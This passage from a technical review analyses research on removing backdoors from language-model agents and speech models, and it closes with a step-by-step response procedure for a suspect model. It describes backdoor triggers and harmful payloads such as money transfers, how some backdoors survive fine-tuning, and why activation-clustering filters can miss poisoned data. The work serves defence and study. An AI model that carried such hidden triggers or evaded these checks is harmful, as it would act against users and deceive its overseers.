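The researchers could see whether an agent recognised a trigger because they had trained it to write a phrase such as "Trigger subnet detected!" before the payload. In 8 of the 19 rerouted pairs, the original trigger set off the second backdoor's payload at least half the time. The paper describes the defender's payload as harmless, but the researchers drew both payloads from the same list of harmful actions. A real defender should choose a harmless payload, since the first step can connect that payload to a trigger that only the attacker knows.

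After the second step, the original backdoor's attack success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. This included 21 of the 22 runs where the training examples showed the agent simply doing the user's task, and 14 of the 18 where they showed it announcing the trigger and refusing the harmful action. However, many of these backdoors had already stopped working after the first step, so these figures overstate the second step's effect.

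The study does not show how quickly a backdoor disappears, because each of the two steps lasted two passes over its training data and the researchers measured the result only at the end. It also did not test the same backdoored agents after an equal amount of clean training without a second backdoor, so it is unclear how much the second backdoor contributed.

Removing one backdoor usually removed others in the same agent. Huang and colleagues planted two to four backdoors at once, which made them harder to remove. The first step alone removed only 28 of 78 (36%). But when the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained that backdoor away, the attack success rate fell below 5% for 52 of the 60 others. This worked least well when the known trigger was the block of network addresses. In one such case, a request in French still caused a money transfer every time. When the defender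 knew none of the triggers and used both steps, the attack success rate fell below 5% for 19 of 21 original backdoors.

The original backdoor never survived unchanged when the second one had the same type of trigger, such as another language. The agent announced triggers of the same type with the same recognition phrase, so the second backdoor may have overwritten a link that both used. The method might work less well without a shared phrase. An attacker has no reason to make an agent announce its trigger, and the *SilentCall* agents did not announce theirs.

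Although one repaired agent behaved normally, the researchers found signs in its intermediate layers that it still recognised the original trigger. They did not test whether later fine-tuning could revive the payload.

### Why the backdoors of 2024 lasted longer

The backdoors in the largest *Sleeper Agents* models survived safety training, and the difference is most likely due to the kind of training. The code models' safety training used only prompts set in 2023, so nothing in it contradicted what they had learned about 2024. The defender's training examples in the newer study also lacked the original trigger, but they taught the agent a very similar rule, in which a detail in the prompt leads to an unrelated tool call. Such examples are more likely to interfere with the original rule.

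The payload could also matter. Insecure code takes a different form in every task, whereas the newer agents had learned one specific action, which might be easier to remove. But the payload in Boisvert and colleagues' τ-Bench agents was also a tool call, and the backdoor survived clean fine-tuning. Poisoned examples made up half of the original training data in both studies, so their share does not explain the difference either. This comparison again suggests that the later training was responsible, although the two studies also used different models and tasks.

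Model size is a third possibility, since Huang and colleagues tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters.

How the attacker wrote the poisoned examples may also affect whether a backdoor survives. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived the first step especially well and rebuilt them with examples from a different teacher model. The rebuilt versions worked just as well at first, but the same training erased four of the five. Some of this change may be chance, because the researchers had picked the five for their durability, and an unusually durable backdoor will often be less durable when rebuilt. A defender who sees only the finished model cannot tell whether its backdoor is the durable kind. Huang and colleagues also did not test their method on backdoors that other researchers have designed specifically to survive repeated fine-tuning.

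### Training against changes inside the model

In 2024, two teams tried to remove backdoors without finding the trigger. They searched for the change that a trigger causes inside the model and trained the model to behave well despite that change.

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, observed that a trigger shifts a model's internal activity in roughly the same direction whatever the rest of the prompt says. Their method looks for one shift, *δ*, that has the same effect as a trigger. Write *F*(*x*, *δ*) for the model's output on prompt *x* when software adds *δ* to the activity at one middle layer, and *ℓ* for a loss that is small when the model is likely to give a certain answer. The method alternates between two steps:

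1. Keep the weights fixed and find the *δ* that minimises the average of *ℓ*(*F*(*x*, *δ*), unwanted answer) − *ℓ*(*F*(*x*, *δ*), safe answer).
2. Keep *δ* fixed and change the weights to minimise the average of *ℓ*(*F*(*x*, *δ*), safe answer), plus the usual loss on ordinary tasks.

The second term in the last step is meant to keep the model useful. The table shows the attack success rates for eight backdoored models with about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the harmful answers, and a code scanner checked the insecure code.

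| Backdoored models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Five that give harmful answers, backdoored by fine-tuning | 76–83% | 0–7.5% |
| Two that give harmful answers, backdoored through human feedback | 92% and 95% | 0.8% each |
| One that writes insecure code | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

The repair took about six minutes, while searching for a trigger in the text took 22.7 hours on the same model. The text search worked only when the defender knew where in the prompt the trigger belonged. When the defender searched in the wrong place, the attack success rate remained above 70%.

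The defender needed to know more about the attack in some tests than in others. For the seven models that gave harmful answers, the unwanted answer to a harmful request was just the word "Sure", which any defender could have chosen. For the insecure-code model, the defender used 1,000 samples of unsafe code from the attacker's own dataset that had been held back from training, which is close to knowing the payload. That test was also small, and zero failures in 17 tasks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 16%.

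Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their method may do little against a payload the defender has not listed as unwanted. Their example is a model that inserts particular web addresses when the defender has trained only against harmful answers. For the same reason, the method would probably do little against the upload in *SilentCall*.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) present the second method in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. It searches for a separate internal change for each prompt and applies it at four layers. They tested the method on five models that gave harmful answers after a trigger word, including two that Zeng and colleagues had also used. The defender did not know the trigger or the exact payload and used a general collection of harmful text.

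A separate model scored the answers for safety, with higher scores for safer answers. For one backdoored model, answers to triggered prompts initially scored −12.9. They scored −8.7 after ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to prefer safe answers, and 2.7 when the researchers added internal changes to that training. Another model's scores on triggered prompts went from −4.6 to −4.3 and then to 0.0, but its answers to untriggered prompts scored 3.9. The trigger therefore still made that model's answers clearly less safe, so the paper's description of the method as very successful in all cases is overstated.

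Sheshadri and colleagues also suggest that their method solves the problem described in *Sleeper Agents*, but they did not test it on the models from that paper. The models they did test all had fewer than 10 billion parameters and used a fixed word as the trigger.

Neither team tested its method on an agent, and nobody seems to have published such a test since. A defender would need to describe unwanted tool calls instead of unwanted answers, which is harder because the same call can be right in one task and harmful in another. For example, training an agent never to send money to a new account would also stop it from paying new suppliers.

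If a scan has recovered the trigger, the owner can edit the weights more precisely. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) found that a single direction in a model's internal activity can represent a backdoor. In the simplest version of such an edit, *v* is that direction, with length 1, and *W* is a matrix of weights that adds to the activity. Replacing *W* with

*W* − *vv*ᵀ*W*

stops the matrix from adding anything along *v*. However, the backdoor direction overlapped with the one the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so removing it outright made the model less safe. The study's own method edits one layer after another while preserving the part involved in refusals. Across six attacks on two model families, it left the lowest attack success rate of the methods compared. It needs no further training, but it does need information about the trigger.

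### Replacing parts of a speech model

The owner of a speech model has another option, because its encoder, connector and language model are separate parts. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) tested which parts can learn a backdoor and which can pass it on. They joined the WavLM encoder to a small language model. They kept the language model's own weights fixed and trained only an adapter for it.

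The trigger was a typewriter click. In one task, the backdoor replaced the transcript with a fixed sentence, but only if clicks occurred throughout the recording. In the other, a single click was enough to make the model label the speaker's emotion as angry. The table gives attack success rates from the first version of the paper. "Clean copy" means a fixed part from a clean model, and "poisoned copy" means one from the fully backdoored model in the first row.

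| Encoder | Connector | Adapter | Transcription | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained on poisoned data | trained on poisoned data | trained on poisoned data | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| clean copy | trained on poisoned data | trained on poisoned data | 91.0% | 93.1% |
| trained on poisoned data | clean copy | trained on poisoned data | 98.7% | 95.9% |
| trained on poisoned data | trained on poisoned data | clean copy | 97.2% | 100% |
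| trained on poisoned data | clean copy | clean copy | 95.9% | 100% |
| clean copy | trained on poisoned data | clean copy | 59.0% | 95.9% |
| clean copy | clean copy | trained on poisoned data | 0% | 49.6% |
| poisoned copy | trained on clean data | trained on clean data | 0% | 99.9% |
| trained on clean data | poisoned copy | trained on clean data | 0% | 19.1% |
| trained on clean data | trained on clean data | poisoned copy | 0% | 17.2% |

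In the 2026 revision, two of the emotion results are lower. The rate is 90.1% when only the encoder is trained on poisoned data, and 63.5% when a poisoned encoder is reused and the other parts are trained on clean data. The exact values may be unreliable because they differ between versions, but both versions show that the encoder can carry the emotion backdoor into a new system.

The results for the two tasks probably differ because of what the encoder's output can convey. A poisoned encoder can give a clicking recording the same kind of output as an angry one, and any new connector trained on clean data will learn to label that output as anger. But clean training never teaches the new parts to produce the attacker's sentence, so nothing links the encoder's output to that sentence. The 0% for transcription means only that the exact sentence did not appear. The transcripts of clicking recordings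 could still have been wrong, as with the siren backdoor described earlier, which disrupted transcription without producing any particular words.

The rates of 17% and 19% for a reused adapter or connector may not be signs of a backdoor. A clean model also mistakes some recordings for angry ones, at a rate of 13.8% in the first version of the paper. That is 3 to 5 percentage points lower, but the published percentages suggest that the rates have different denominators. The 13.8% fits 113 of 820 test recordings, whereas the other two fit 117 and 130 of the 680 recordings that were not angry. If all 113 were mistakes, the clean model's rate on those 680 would be 16.6%, and the gap would shrink to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. Normal accuracy also varied between 46% and 71% across these experiments, so a gap of that size could easily come from random variation in training.

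Fortier and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoor from the reused encoder by retraining it on clean recordings from the same collection. Before retraining, the attack's success rate on the emotion task was 99.9%. Retraining only the last 15 layers lowered it to 95.4%, but retraining all 24 lowered it to 19.1% and improved normal accuracy. The first nine layers therefore seem to have held an essential part of the backdoor. An owner who follows the common practice of freezing the early layers may leave such a backdoor in place.

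Retraining on a different collection of emotional speech also lowered the attack success rate on that collection to between 11% and 14%, close to a clean model's 13%. But accuracy on the original collection fell from 53% to between 21% and 23%, which is not much better than guessing among six emotions. The low attack success rates on the original collection are therefore little evidence of whether the backdoor was removed.

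Repairs of the speech backdoors described earlier also worked on some models but not on others.

### Why filtering by activations can miss the poison

An owner who still has the training data could instead remove the poisoned examples and train again. One common filter, activation clustering, records a model's internal activity for each training example and divides the examples into two groups. This works if the poisoned examples end up together, so that the owner can discard their group.

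In the revised version of their paper, Fortier and colleagues report that poisoned recordings did not separate from clean ones in a model trained on several tasks. A likely reason is that such a model has to represent the speaker's age, gender and emotion as well as the words. Dividing the recordings into two groups splits them by whichever difference is largest, which may not be the trigger.

A simple calculation shows how large the trigger's effect would have to be. Suppose a share *p* of the recordings contains the trigger, which moves the model's activity by a distance *d*. Some other trait, such as the speaker's gender, divides the recordings evenly and moves the activity by *g*. These two differences contribute

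*p*(1 − *p*)*d*²  and  *g*²/4

to the total variation. In the emotion experiment, 8.3% of the training recordings were poisoned. For the trigger to contribute more, *d* would have to be at least

√(0.25 / (0.083 × 0.917)) ≈ 1.8

times as large as *g*. Examining one label at a time makes this easier. If the six emotions were equally common, poisoned recordings would make up about a third of those labelled angry, and *d* would need to be only about 1.06 times *g*. But this does not help with transcription, where there are no such labels to sort by.

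A backdoor can also work well without producing a large difference, as in the voice-triggered model that Krčo and colleagues trained in a single phase.

If the filter divides the recordings by gender, discarding one group removes about half of the poisoned examples and half of the clean ones. The poisoned share stays about the same, and the remaining poisoned examples may still be enough to plant the backdoor. Using more groups could isolate the poisoned examples, but the owner would then have to decide which of many small groups is suspicious, and some may stand out only because the speakers have a rare accent.

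Comparing each label with the recording is a better check for this kind of attack. An independent recogniser would show that the attacker's sentence does not match the speech, and an independent emotion classifier could pick out calm speech labelled as angry. This check would not find poisoned examples whose labels are correct.

### An order of steps for a suspect model

The following order puts the cheap and reversible steps first. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

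1. **Isolate the system.** Remove its access to the network, accounts and backups, and save an exact copy of every part. A model on an isolated machine cannot send data out, even if its weights contain a backdoor.
2. **Find the part responsible.** Repeat the suspicious request with an empty memory, then without the skills, then without each adapter, and finally with another model. Change one thing at a time. Keep the speech encoder and connector on the list if the system has them.
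3. **Replace that part if a clean one exists.** Get it from an independent source. After replacing a speech encoder, retrain the connector and adapter on clean data, because they learned to work with the old one.
4. **If the model has to stay, choose a repair that fits what is known.** If the trigger is known, train on examples that contain it and show normal behaviour, or edit the weights. If only the payload is known, train against internal changes. If neither is known, retrain all the layers on clean examples of the agent's real work. That last option gives the least assurance.
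5. **Run a fresh test after each change.** Use requests that played no part in the repair, including the original suspicious request and close variations of it. Log every tool call and look for any unwanted action, since the old trigger may now have a different payload. Measure ordinary performance as well, because a broken model can have a low attack success rate.
6. **Rebuild the surroundings.** Restore memory records, skills and settings only from sources that someone has checked. Then test the complete agent in the compressed form that will run.
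7. **Return access gradually.** Start with read-only tasks and keep an independent check on each tool call. If the trigger was never found, do not give the repaired model permission to make payments or delete data without a person's approval.
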